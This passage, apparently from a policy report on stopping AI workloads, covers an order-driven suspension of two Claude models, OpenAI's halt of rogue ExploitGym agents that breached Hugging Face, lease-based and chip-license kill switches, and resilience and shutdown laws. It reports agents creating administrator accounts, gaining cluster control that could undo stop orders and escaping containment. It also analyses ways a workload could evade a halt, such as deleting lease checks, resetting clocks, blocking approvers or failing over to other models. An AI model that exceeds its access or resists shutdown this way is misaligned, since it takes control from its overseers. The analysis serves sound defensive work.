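| Claude in Foundry, on Anthropic's hosting | Anthropic | Anthropic, or Microsoft by refusing sign-ins |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft, for the service it sells | Microsoft, perhaps at OpenAI's request |
| OpenAI's models on Bedrock | AWS | AWS, perhaps at OpenAI's request |

If AWS alone closed Bedrock, the more than 100,000 customers who use Claude there would lose that access but could sign up for Claude elsewhere. The developer is better placed to withdraw a model everywhere. Anthropic received the US order against foreign access to Fable and Mythos at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026 and disabled both models late that day, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) does not distinguish between clouds, so it does not show whether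 Anthropic could end all access alone or needed the providers' help.

OpenAI might find it harder to withdraw a model from Azure against Microsoft's wishes. Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's models until 2032, and OpenAI's announcement does not explain what would happen if the two companies disagreed about a shutdown.

An application may also keep running after the model it uses is withdrawn. A company can program an AI agent to call another developer's model when the first model stops responding. To stop the agent, an operator would have to get access to the machine that runs its program or cut off every model it can use.

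### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. These open-weight models are the extreme case of a dispersed workload, because no operator controls all the copies. The developer can delete the original file, but that doesn't affect copies in other people's data centers. A cloud provider that recognizes the model can refuse to run it, but that decision doesn't bind other providers or private owners.

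An operator who controls the machines and address of a particular workload, such as a chatbot built on a downloaded model, can still shut it down like any other program. The owner, or someone else, can then start a new one from another copy of the weights. Hardware limits this for the largest models, because each running copy needs a server full of accelerators, but small models can run on a laptop.

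Governments can restrict the use of these models by law. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) mentions reports that the US government has considered restricting Americans' access to Chinese open-weight models. If allied countries followed, one government's policy could cut companies there off from both their main supply and their fallback. Someone willing to break the law could still run existing copies.

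### Bargaining power, resilience and sovereignty

Owners have good reasons to want several providers, but some of these reasons call for setups that are harder to stop than others. To gain bargaining power, a company only needs a workload portable enough that its threat to move is credible. Its current provider can still stop the workload but cannot prevent the company from restarting it elsewhere. For resilience, the company also needs a standby or a running copy at the second provider before the first one fails.

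Local hosting appeals to governments because it offers sovereignty. In a white paper that has not been peer reviewed, Andrew Rogoyski and Alan Woodward recommend running frontier AI locally to protect against a "foreign kill switch", according to the University of Surrey. The June order lends their argument some support, since users in allied countries lost both Claude models without warning and had to wait until the US lifted the controls on 1 July. But a British copy that could keep running despite a mistaken American order could also do so when the order was justified, because the power to stop it would have passed from American to British authorities.

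More copies also mean more chances for a halt to fail. Suppose a workload runs at three providers, and each independently has a 90% chance of stopping its copy within an hour. The chance that all three succeed is about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Independence between providers makes a simultaneous outage unlikely, but it also makes a complete halt less likely unless the providers coordinate.

An owner who uses one deployment tool for all providers and duplicates everything else can halt the workload from one place and keep most of the resilience. With a multi-cluster scheduler such as Karmada, a single change to the scheduler's record of the workload can remove the copies at every provider, but a failure of the scheduler doesn't stop any of them. This method works only if the owner cooperates or someone else can take over the owner's account.

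## What a coordinated halt demands of those who carry it out

An operator who manages a workload through one deployment tool can use it to stop every copy the tool started, but not a copy that somebody started without it. The operator therefore first needs a complete list of the places where the workload runs or could run.

### From the inventory to the restart

The inventory has to cover running copies, standbys, stored weights and checkpoints, models derived from the original, and the records automation would use to restart the workload. If a company has 100 copies and a 99% chance of listing each one correctly, its chance of listing them all is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, assuming that omissions are unrelated. Omissions probably cluster, for example because one team never registers its experiments. The list would then be complete more often, but a faulty list would miss several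 copies at once.

Somebody also needs the authority to order the halt. Inside a company, that person needs permission to stop work that may belong to another team. A government needs legal power over whoever controls the machines. The order must then go through a channel that neither the halt nor the emergency that prompted it can block. During the AWS outage of October 2025, some customers could not sign in to the management website or open a support case, so an operator would want separate emergency logins and the telephone numbers of people at each site.

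With those in place, the operator can proceed in four steps:

1. Freeze launches, so that failover cannot start new copies.
2. Stop the running copies.
3. Revoke the workload's credentials, so that anything the operator missed loses access to data and other services.
4. Lock the stored weights, checkpoints and backups, so that nobody can load them again.

Revoking credentials before the freeze can trigger automated repairs. In the AWS outage, automation tried to replace database machines whose credentials had expired. But if a workload is using its credentials to break into other people's systems, the operator would probably revoke them first. Locking the data can usually wait, because running copies already hold the weights in memory. It should come earlier if someone might copy the files before then.

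The operator then has to verify each grade of halt separately. Test requests can show whether users still reach the workload, but only inspecting the machines can show whether it is still running. Trying to start a copy shows whether the freeze holds. Somebody also has to decide when the workload may return and keep everyone else from restarting it sooner.

### Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

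Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while only selected partners could use Mythos. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, summarizes reports that Amazon's chief executive raised this with senior US officials on 11 June.

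Officials first asked Anthropic to pause the models, without success, according to an administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On Friday the Commerce Secretary sent a letter placing both models under export controls, which restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

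The table shows what followed that evening. The times come from Anthropic's statement, from copies of status notices in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), and from the software developer Willison (2026), who ran a script that sent Fable a short message about once a minute.

| Eastern time | Event | Time since the order arrived |
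|---|---|---|
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the order | 0 |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic announces the suspension on its status page | 3 hours 29 minutes |
| 9:01 p.m. | Willison can still use Fable | 3 hours 40 minutes |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS announces that it is revoking access at Anthropic's request | 4 hours 5 minutes |
| 9:59 p.m. | Willison's requests start to fail | 4 hours 38 minutes |

Willison tested only his own account, so other customers may have lost access earlier or later. But he could still use Fable more than an hour after Anthropic announced the suspension, so an operator should not treat an announcement as verification that a halt has taken effect.

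Anthropic's statements do not explain why the suspension took more than four hours. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that officials gave the company 90 minutes. If that period began when the letter arrived, it ended at 6:51 p.m., three hours before Willison lost access. The argument over whether to act took longer than the suspension, with at least 17 hours between the first reported warning and the order.

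Redundancy does not seem to have been the obstacle. AWS offered the models in several regions, and Anthropic asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to the notice that Pingoru copied. Anthropic therefore acted through the provider, at least on Amazon's Bedrock service. Failover can send a request to another copy of a model, but that does not help a customer who has lost access in every region.

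The published evidence does not show that the model stopped running. Anthropic wrote that it was disabling the models for customers and removing access, but it did not mention shutting down machines, and the order did not require it to. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so American staff could presumably have kept running the model internally. The company also developed and tested a new safeguard during the suspension, which may have required running the model.

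The government controlled the restart. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that officials approved the return of Mythos to a group of US organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable on its own services the next day, after more than 18 days offline, and promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's cloud as soon as it could. The models had stayed offline because the company obeyed the order, and an uncooperative owner could presumably have restored them just as quickly.

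### OpenAI's search for running copies

OpenAI had more trouble with its inventory. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Most of them used a research model that OpenAI had not released. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes how it halted the test and the model:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Stopped the active ExploitGym runs, blocked new ones and cut off outgoing network access for research workloads |
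| 23 July | By this date, had reports that every workload using the model's family had shut down, and had locked the weights |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference (answering queries) with the research model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | Found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family |

OpenAI does not explain why it still had training and inference to stop on 25 July if every workload had shut down by 23 July. The two entries may cover different kinds of work, or the earlier reports may have been incomplete. The checkpoint found on 29 July is clearer evidence of a missing inventory. OpenAI describes it as "low-traffic", which may be one reason people overlooked it, since a search that starts with the busiest machines will find a rarely used copy last.

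OpenAI's report does not mention failover or an orchestrator restarting anything OpenAI had stopped. This is only weak evidence that nothing restarted, because the report is mainly about security and OpenAI might not have thought a restarted container worth including. Even if nothing restarted, redundancy could have slowed the halt by adding more copies to find.

The longest delays came earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious network activity, which they traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. Apart from an interruption in early July, the test ran until OpenAI stopped it 23 days after the first alert.

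That interruption shows the risk of restarting too soon. On 5 July, responders took a compromised server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They blocked the weaknesses they had found, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the public internet through another weakness. The leaders of the incident response had not yet grasped how much the agents were communicating with one another.

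OpenAI was more cautious after 20 July. It began rebuilding the affected cluster, its database and its storage from scratch. It also moved the model family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began rekeying the checkpoints, presumably so the old keys would no longer work. Each workload needs separate clearance before it can run again, with conditions on its network access, monitoring and review.

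The responders also had to secure the systems they were using. In the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and closed a path through which agents could gain full control of a Kubernetes cluster. Someone with that control can undo a stop order, so if agents might have it, the operator needs a way to halt the workload from outside the cluster, such as the cloud provider's control plane or people who can disconnect the machines.

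### Who may stop an agent, and how soon

Since the incident, OpenAI has given responders 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before an experiment is paused. It monitors its models' written reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour, and those responders may end the experiment themselves. If the time for ruling out a false alarm starts when the page arrives, up to an hour could pass between detection and the pause.

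The new rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue a run, so an unresolved doubt is enough to justify a pause. In June, staff let a run continue even though they had confirmed that the activity was real. The rule does not help if the monitors miss the activity or if responders wrongly conclude that an alert is false.

OpenAI is also developing a tool to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or test. The tool was unfinished when OpenAI published its report on 26 August. It could replace a search of several days with a single query, but only for correctly labelled workloads, and OpenAI describes it as covering evaluations, not training runs. The company also plans to clarify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart.

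The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has similarly advised other organizations that use AI agents to settle before deployment who can stop an agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency added interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems had acted without permission. One government-backed assessment had found 19 cases in which agents took actions involving real people or organizations, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

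The August advice is that organizations should be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner explains in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that stopping the agent's process may not be enough, and that operators should also be able to cut its network access and its connection to the model. If they cut only the connection to the model, the agent might still be able to call another company's model.

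Other parts of the advice would help with inventory and verification. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity, so that its actions are not mistaken for a human user's, and keeping logs that nobody can alter. It also recommends naming the people responsible for each agent, and suggests running early experiments in office hours, when someone is there to intervene.

The advice is not binding, and it is easier to follow inside one organization than across several. A hospital that rents a model can disconnect its own agents within minutes, but it has no power over the model's other customers. "Immediately" is stricter than the hour that OpenAI's rule could allow.

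### Harm to other customers

Customers who had done nothing wrong lost Fable and Mythos as well, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A company that could sort its users quickly could have kept some of them online, but only by collecting sensitive information about all of them beforehand.

Two days after the order, more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They argued that it had taken the best tools away from people who find and fix software flaws. Earlier that month, Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organizations. The executives had an interest in getting the models back, and they gave no estimate of the damage in the passages Bloomberg Government quotes. But the conflict they describe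 is real, because the same model can find flaws for both attackers and defenders.

The availability of other models limited the harm. Willison's failed request returned a message recommending Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover. Switching was harder for programs that specified Fable by name. Netlify, a web-hosting company that forwards its customers' requests to AI models, reported on 13 June that requests for Fable were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). Netlify marked the incident as resolved two days later, although Fable did not return until July.

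A model is easier to halt before people depend on it. OpenAI's halt disrupted its customers much less because the research model was not on sale, and the company reports no effect on the availability of its products. Most of the disruption presumably fell on its own researchers, including those whose unrelated workloads lost network access on 20 July. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, also took part in the attack, but the stops the company lists for July concern the test and the research model's family. OpenAI attributes most of the attack to the research model and notes that its products have safeguards that the test lacked.

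A halt that AI companies consider unfair could also do harm later by making the next one harder, since governments would depend on these companies for an inventory and for much of the verification. A legal expert quoted anonymously by Bloomberg Government asks why companies would continue to cooperate with government testing if it can lead to such an order. In Nolan's account, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warns that companies may become less open about their models.

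### A stop mechanism as a target

Preparing a fast worldwide stop also creates a danger. An intruder or dissatisfied employee who controlled the mechanism could take a hospital's AI tools offline or demand money to restore them. The owner's testing would make the mechanism more reliable for an attacker too.

Owners can reduce this risk by requiring several people to approve a stop. Suppose that each approver responds in time with a probability of 90%, and that an intruder has a 1% chance of taking over any one approver's login. If these events are all independent, three possible rules compare as follows:

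| Who must approve | Chance that a justified stop goes through | Chance that an intruder can trigger one |
|---|---|---|
| One particular person | 90% | 1% |
| Any three of five people | 99.1% | 0.001% |
| All five people | 59% | Practically zero |

Requiring approval from any three of five people is safer and more dependable than relying on one person, but this advantage depends on the approvers being independent. If all five sign in through the same identity system, an intruder who controls that system can approve the halt alone, and if the system fails, nobody can approve it. The approvers therefore need to sign in through separate systems, and preferably have separate ways of reaching one another.

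Limiting what the halt mechanism can do also limits the damage an intruder could cause with it. The mechanism can have a separate command for each model or test, and no power to delete data or start programs. An intruder could then cause an outage, which engineers can reverse, but could not destroy the only copy of the weights. Small stops can also have looser rules than large ones. OpenAI lets a single team end one experiment, which makes sense because a mistake wastes a few hours of research. Stopping a model for all its customers justifies requiring more approvals.

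Engineers can run drills to test whether a coordinated halt works. They can stop a workload in one region, look for copies that still respond, and add them to the inventory. They can also practice reaching three approvers on a Sunday night. Drills can cause outages, as Dropbox's first unplugging test did, so starting with one cell or a region with little traffic is safer.

These measures offer little protection against a mistaken order from people entitled to give it. The White House adviser David Sacks defended the June order by saying a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the most serious result, a demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic was defending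 its own product, but if its tests are right, the suspension removed very little danger. More approvers would help in such a case only if they examined the evidence themselves, which takes time.

Fear of misuse can also leave gaps in the inventory. Nolan reports that after the June order, the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau warned that a country dependent on foreign technology could be unplugged overnight. Governments that host their own copies for this reason may not want to disclose the location of every copy.

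An attacker might also target the stop mechanism to keep a workload running. OpenAI advises organizations to assume that AI models may attack the systems that control them. If a stop needs approval from three of five people, an attacker can prevent it by keeping any three of them from responding. Lowering the requirement to two approvals would force the attacker to block four people, but an intruder would then need only two logins to trigger a false stop.

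## Execution by lease: work that stops unless renewed

A workload normally runs until somebody stops it, so an attacker can keep it running by blocking the stop order. A lease is permission to act that expires unless someone renews it. A workload that depends on a lease therefore stops when renewals cease, whether the people in charge have refused to renew it or have lost contact.

### A term and a clock

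Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed the method to keep office workstations from using outdated copies of shared files. In their example, a workstation fetches a typesetting program from a central server and receives a ten-second lease on it. During those ten seconds, the workstation can use its copy without checking with the server, and the server blocks any change to the original unless the workstation approves it. If the workstation crashes or loses its connection, the server waits for the lease to run out and then allows the change, without having to reach the workstation.

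For files that many machines read and people seldom change, the paper describes a shortcut in which the server broadcasts a lease renewal to all machines at regular intervals. When someone wants to change a file, the server leaves that file out of the next broadcast and waits for the existing leases on it to expire. It needs no replies and no list of the machines that hold copies. A halt could work the same way. This would have helped OpenAI in July 2026, when it found another running checkpoint nine days after it began its halt, but only if that checkpoint could not have run without a lease.

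The wait is safe only if the clocks are roughly right. Suppose the system that grants leases approves a last ten-minute lease at noon. If the machine that holds the lease counts from when it sent its request, it stops by 12:10, however long the reply took. Counting from the reply's arrival would add the delay, so Gray and Cheriton subtract the delay and an allowance for clock error from the term. After renewals cease, work therefore continues for at most the term plus the clock error. A machine whose clock runs 1% slow takes 600 / 0.99 = 606 seconds to count ten minutes, so it would run six seconds too long.

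A slow clock on the machine or a fast clock at the issuer is dangerous because the issuer may treat the work as stopped while it is still running. The opposite errors only stop the work early.

### Ten thousand machines on ten-minute leases

Suppose a workload runs on 10,000 machines with ten-minute leases, and each machine renews every five minutes. The issuer handles about 33 renewals per second (10,000 / 300). A machine has ten minutes left just after renewing and five minutes left just before its next renewal. If the issuer stops renewing, all the machines keep running for the first five minutes. They then stop at a steady rate, half of them by 7.5 minutes and all of them by ten, plus clock error.

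An accidental failure of the issuer has the same effect, because work stops when permission is lost (the design is "fail-closed"). The workload keeps running through an outage of up to about five minutes and begins to shut down if the outage lasts longer. A conventional synchronous training run would stop completely after about five minutes, when the first machine drops out.

The table shows how the term changes these figures for 10,000 machines that each renew halfway through their term. It leaves out clock error.

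| Term | Renewals per second | Last machine stops after | Longest outage that stops nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 333 | 1 minute | 30 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 33 | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 5.6 | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| 1 day | 0.23 | 1 day | 12 hours |
| 1 week | 0.03 | 1 week | 3.5 days |

Renewing leases more often helps a workload survive somewhat longer issuer outages. Ten-minute leases renewed every minute would survive a nine-minute outage, but would require 167 renewals per second. No schedule lets the whole workload survive an outage longer than the lease term, so an owner who wants it to survive a day-long outage has to accept that a halt may take more than a day.

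Google has run a lease issuer with much shorter terms. Its Chubby service lets programs agree on, for example, which copy of a database is the primary. Each program holds a lease that Chubby normally extends by 12 seconds at a time, or by up to about 60 seconds under heavy load (Burrows, 2006, *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*). One typical installation handled 1,000 to 2,000 requests per second, 93% of them renewals, so one-minute leases for 10,000 machines would have been a light load twenty years ago.

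Outages are a bigger problem than load. A sample of Chubby installations had 61 outages in a combined 700 days of operation. Nine lasted 30 seconds or more, or about one every 78 days per installation. If an issuer this reliable granted one-minute leases, renewed every 30 seconds, it would accidentally stop some machines four or five times a year. Ten-minute leases renewed every five minutes would leave a five-minute margin, but Burrows does not say how many of the nine outages lasted longer than that. The count also excludes maintenance that shut down a whole data center.

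Programs can turn a short interruption into a long one. One Google system, which ran on hundreds of machines, started a recovery lasting tens of minutes every time Chubby chose a new master server. A workload under lease needs a quick way to resume, or each accidental stop will last far longer than the outage that caused it.

### What enforces the expiry

A lease halts a workload only if something that the workload cannot alter enforces the expiry. Gray and Cheriton assume that the holder obeys the lease, and their guarantee does not cover components that behave arbitrarily or deceptively. If the check is in the workload's own program, an AI agent that can edit the program can delete it. If the operating system makes the check, an agent with administrator rights can turn it off or set the clock back. This is a realistic possibility, because OpenAI's agents had given themselves administrator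 rights by July 2026.

Many leases in cloud software govern only the management of machines, so work already running on them continues when the lease lapses. When AWS's leases on its physical servers lapsed in October 2025, for example, those servers could not start new virtual machines, but existing ones kept running. An operator who tried to halt a workload by letting Kubernetes Leases expire could end up with more copies than before, because Kubernetes would start replacements without stopping the originals.

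Chubby's leases are also for coordination. A program whose lease runs out has another 45 seconds to reconnect before it loses its session and its locks, and its developers decide what it does then. The locks are advisory, so a program without the lock can still use the file or service the lock is meant to protect, unless the server receiving its requests checks them. Chubby can give a program a token called a sequencer to attach to each request, and the server rejects any request whose token is out of date. The program keeps running but can no longer change anything on that server. A payment system or code repository could use such a check to limit the harm from a workload that nobody has managed to stop.

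A lease that gates execution has to stop the processor when it expires. In a data center, a small controller could do this by cutting the server's power, provided that programs on the server cannot reach the controller. This may not need much new technology. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to data center controls, among which they list kill switches for chips. They rate software-only controls as far less ready and warn that these may be easier to subvert.

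The lease also has to apply when a machine starts. Otherwise an orchestrator could restart the workload a few seconds after the lease stopped it. If every start needs a lease, failover is much less of an obstacle, because a standby in another region cannot start without the issuer's approval. An operator could then halt copies in three regions with one decision, without disabling failover in each region or shutting down the sites in a particular order. With ten-minute leases, the last copy would stop about ten minutes later.

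### Operating licenses for AI chips

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes building this kind of enforcement into AI chips. A security module would block a chip unless its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls it) was up to date and, where the rules require one, it had a current operating license. The license is a key, like a software product key, that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically.

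The main purpose was to enforce export controls, since a smuggled chip would stop working when its license ran out. But the same mechanism could halt dangerous work on legally bought chips. Knight (2024), in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, quotes Tim Fist, a co-author of the report, as suggesting that permission to deploy a model could also depend on its score on a safety test.

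Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, works out a version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips through a firmware update:

1. The regulator sends the chip's owner a small signed file, which names the chip and states how many clock cycles it may run.
2. The chip checks the signature and its own identity number, and makes sure that it has not used this license before.
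3. It counts down the cycles as it works.
4. When the count reaches zero, it halts until it has another valid license.

Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At two billion cycles per second, that lasts 500,000 seconds, or 5.8 days. An owner who had saved four licenses could keep the chip running for 23 days after the regulator stopped issuing them. To discourage stockpiling, the regulator could demand proof that the chip has used its earlier licenses before granting more.

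Firmware is vulnerable to someone who can open the hardware. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore moves the check into the chip's circuits. The design relies on expiring permission because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown location, shielded and offline.

Thousands of small security blocks spread over the chip would each control a simple but essential operation, such as routing data left or right. Each block has its own allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on. To get more, the block generates a random number, and the regulator signs a license valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse the license. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would take up about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 AI chip.

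Redundancy on this chip makes the halt harder to evade, whereas in a cloud service the workload may keep running if an operator overlooks one copy. To evade the halt, somebody has to defeat most of the blocks on the chip without damaging the circuits beside them, and then do the same on thousands of other chips.

This is weaker than a true lease in one respect. The blocks count operations rather than hours, so an owner could leave a chip powered on but idle and save the allowance for later. An operator who waited a week could not be sure that every chip had used up its allowance. The regulator could limit this by granting small allowances, or by adding an expiry date, which would need a clock that the owner cannot tamper with.

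Both of Petrie's designs switch a whole chip on or off. To stop one AI model, a regulator would have to refuse licenses for every chip that might run it, including many doing harmless work. Petrie suggests that future versions could permit only particular model weights or approved workloads.

### Chips already in service

CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make such mechanisms secure enough, so firms that started then would finish between July 2025 and January 2028. Petrie's firmware version was supposed to be quicker and, in the best case, could have been ready by April 2025. But in July 2025 Barnett and colleagues still put controls built into chips in their lowest category of readiness, for technologies without a working prototype.

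Some of the difficulties concern security. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, also raise the problem of protecting owners' trade secrets. They treat chip licenses as an option governments and developers may choose in future if the risks justify it or they distrust a chip's owner.

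Attaching a tamper-resistant processor to chips already in use might be quicker. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, propose such a device for international agreements because it could give other countries verifiable evidence of what a chip has done and will do. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then retrofit it.

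Petrie's embedded blocks can only go into new chips. Hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, so chips built to a design published in September 2025 are very unlikely to be in service in October 2026. Even after they arrive, the older chips will remain. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that pace continued and every new chip needed a license from a certain date, half of the total would be under license after ten months and 94% after 40 months. But the unlicensed chips, apart from those that had worn out, would still have the computing power they had on the starting date, which would be enough to run any model that already ran on them then. Governments would still need inspections and a list of sites for these chips.

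Owners have little reason to accept a license that can stop their work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which calls the mechanism a "pause button", says manufacturers would probably include it only if regulation or a treaty required them to. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests using existing US export rules to give favorable treatment on future chip purchases only to owners who install the firmware. CNAS proposes rewarding manufacturers with better access to foreign markets.

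When the US government had Fable and Mythos taken offline in June 2026, it depended on Anthropic to carry out the order. A regulator that issued chip licenses could stop the machines without the company's help, though only if the company's chips needed licenses.

### An issuer that fails, refuses or loses its keys

Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue unlimited licenses and defeat the halt, while destroying every copy of the key would permanently disable all the chips that depended on it. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends encrypted backups in several places, and separate keys for separate batches of chips so that one theft does not unlock them all. It also recommends licenses that last for days, to allow time to restore a broken connection or carry new licenses to the site on a storage device.

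Licenses that last for days are too slow for some emergencies, such as an AI agent that is already attacking a hospital. They could still stop a training run that needs months, or keep a workload from returning after an operator has stopped it some other way.

The issuer could also become a tool of coercion. A government that controlled it could disable another country's chips by doing nothing, and then blame a technical fault. This would give countries that already worry about a foreign kill switch a stronger reason to build or buy chips without one. Petrie's 2024 paper advises against letting chip manufacturers decide on licenses, because they have commercial interests of their own, and suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two thirds of them. With three regulators, the choices are as follows:

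| Signatures a license needs | Refusals needed for a halt | Regulators that can fail without stopping the chips | Keys a thief needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Any two | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| All three | 1 | 0 | 3 |

If only one of the three regulators has to sign a license, an owner refused by one can apply to the others. To stop the workload, the operator must get all three to refuse, just as it must block every region the workload could fail over to, although persuading three regulators may be easier than finding 10,000 machines. If all three must sign, any regulator can halt the chips alone, and so can anyone who coerces that regulator or cuts its connection. Requiring two signatures avoids both extremes, but the chips keep running as long as two regulators are willing to sign.

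A single regulator would also want its lease issuer to survive the loss of a server. Chubby typically uses five replicas, which elect a master by majority vote. A new master usually takes over within a few seconds, though this has sometimes taken 30 seconds. The new master cannot determine exactly which leases the old one granted last, so it waits out the longest possible term.

Such a change of master can make an operator wait another full lease term to be sure that the workload has stopped. Suppose the issuer stops renewing ten-minute leases at noon and its master fails at 12:09. The machines still stop by about 12:10, but unless the replicas have a record of the last renewal, nobody can be certain of this until 12:19. A majority of the replicas must also record the decision to stop renewing. If only the failed master had stored it, the new master would start renewing the workload's leases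 again.

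## Laws that require redundancy and laws that would require a shutdown

Few owners will build a lease or any other stop mechanism unless a law requires one. European and British law has so far pushed many of them toward redundancy instead, by requiring banks, payment firms and cloud providers to show that they can recover from an outage. In 2026, American lawmakers proposed requiring AI companies to be able to stop their systems, so a company could end up subject to both requirements.

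### What resilience law demands

Four sets of rules matter most for cloud workloads. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers finance, and the NIS2 directive covers a wider range of essential services. British financial regulators have one regime for financial firms and another for those firms' most important suppliers.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Distance between sites | Recovery time |
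|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Banks, insurers, exchanges and other financial companies in the EU | Required only of securities depositories, with no figure | Each company sets its own |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organizations in listed sectors, including cloud and data-center providers | None in the directive | None in the directive |
| UK impact tolerances | Banks, insurers, exchanges and payment firms, among others | None | Each firm sets its own |
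| UK critical third parties | Suppliers that the Treasury designates | None | Each supplier sets its own |

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial companies to keep backups and, unless they are very small, spare computing capacity. For each function, they must set a target for how quickly it is restored (the recovery time objective, or RTO) and a limit on how much recent data can be lost (the recovery point objective, or RPO). They must also test their recovery plans at least once a year, including a switch from the main systems to the redundant ones. If an outside technology provider supports a critical function, the company also needs a plan for leaving that provider without interrupting its business.

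Securities depositories keep the official records of who owns shares and bonds. DORA requires each depository to have a second site far enough away that one event would not hit both. Supplementary rules also require depositories and clearing houses to restore critical functions within two hours, a limit that does not apply to ordinary banks.

NIS2 requires organizations to have measures for backup management and disaster recovery. A 2024 EU regulation adds detail for cloud providers, data-center operators and some other digital companies. They must store backups far enough from the main site to escape a disaster there, and they need at least partial redundancy in their systems and facilities.

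British rules require a bank to identify the important services it provides to customers, such as payments, and set an impact tolerance for each. This is the most disruption the bank could accept, measured at least partly in time. Since March 2025, banks must be able to stay within these tolerances during severe but plausible disruption. A designated supplier must set similar limits for the services the financial system relies on and prepare for its contracts to end.

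### The American bill with a government order

No shutdown proposal has yet become law in the United States. The table shows who would decide on a shutdown and who would have to carry it out.

| Proposal | Who decides | Who carries it out | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, US House | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Companies that sell access to large AI systems | Introduced on 23 July |
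| AI Emergency Button Act, US Senate | The company | Companies that sell advanced AI models | Blocked from fast passage on 16 September |
| California's recommendations | State officials | Large AI developers | Not binding |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed of the proposed shutdown laws. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, published a draft dated 13 July, ten days before the bill was introduced as H.R. 9917, so some wording may have changed. The draft applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It covers companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the system from answering queries, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

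The Secretary could order any of these steps after determining that a serious incident had occurred. Such incidents include an AI system interfering with a shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage without anyone intending it. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime.

Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. That maximum would be almost 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from its AI system, but only a tenth of the daily revenue of one that earns $73 billion a year. The government could also sue, and a court order might deter the larger company more than the fine.

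The draft would let the government order a workload cut off and stopped, but it does less to keep the workload stopped. It would require the company to preserve the model's weights, which investigators may need, but not to lock them or to remove the records that automation could use to restart the model. The draft also has no procedure for lifting an order once the danger has passed.

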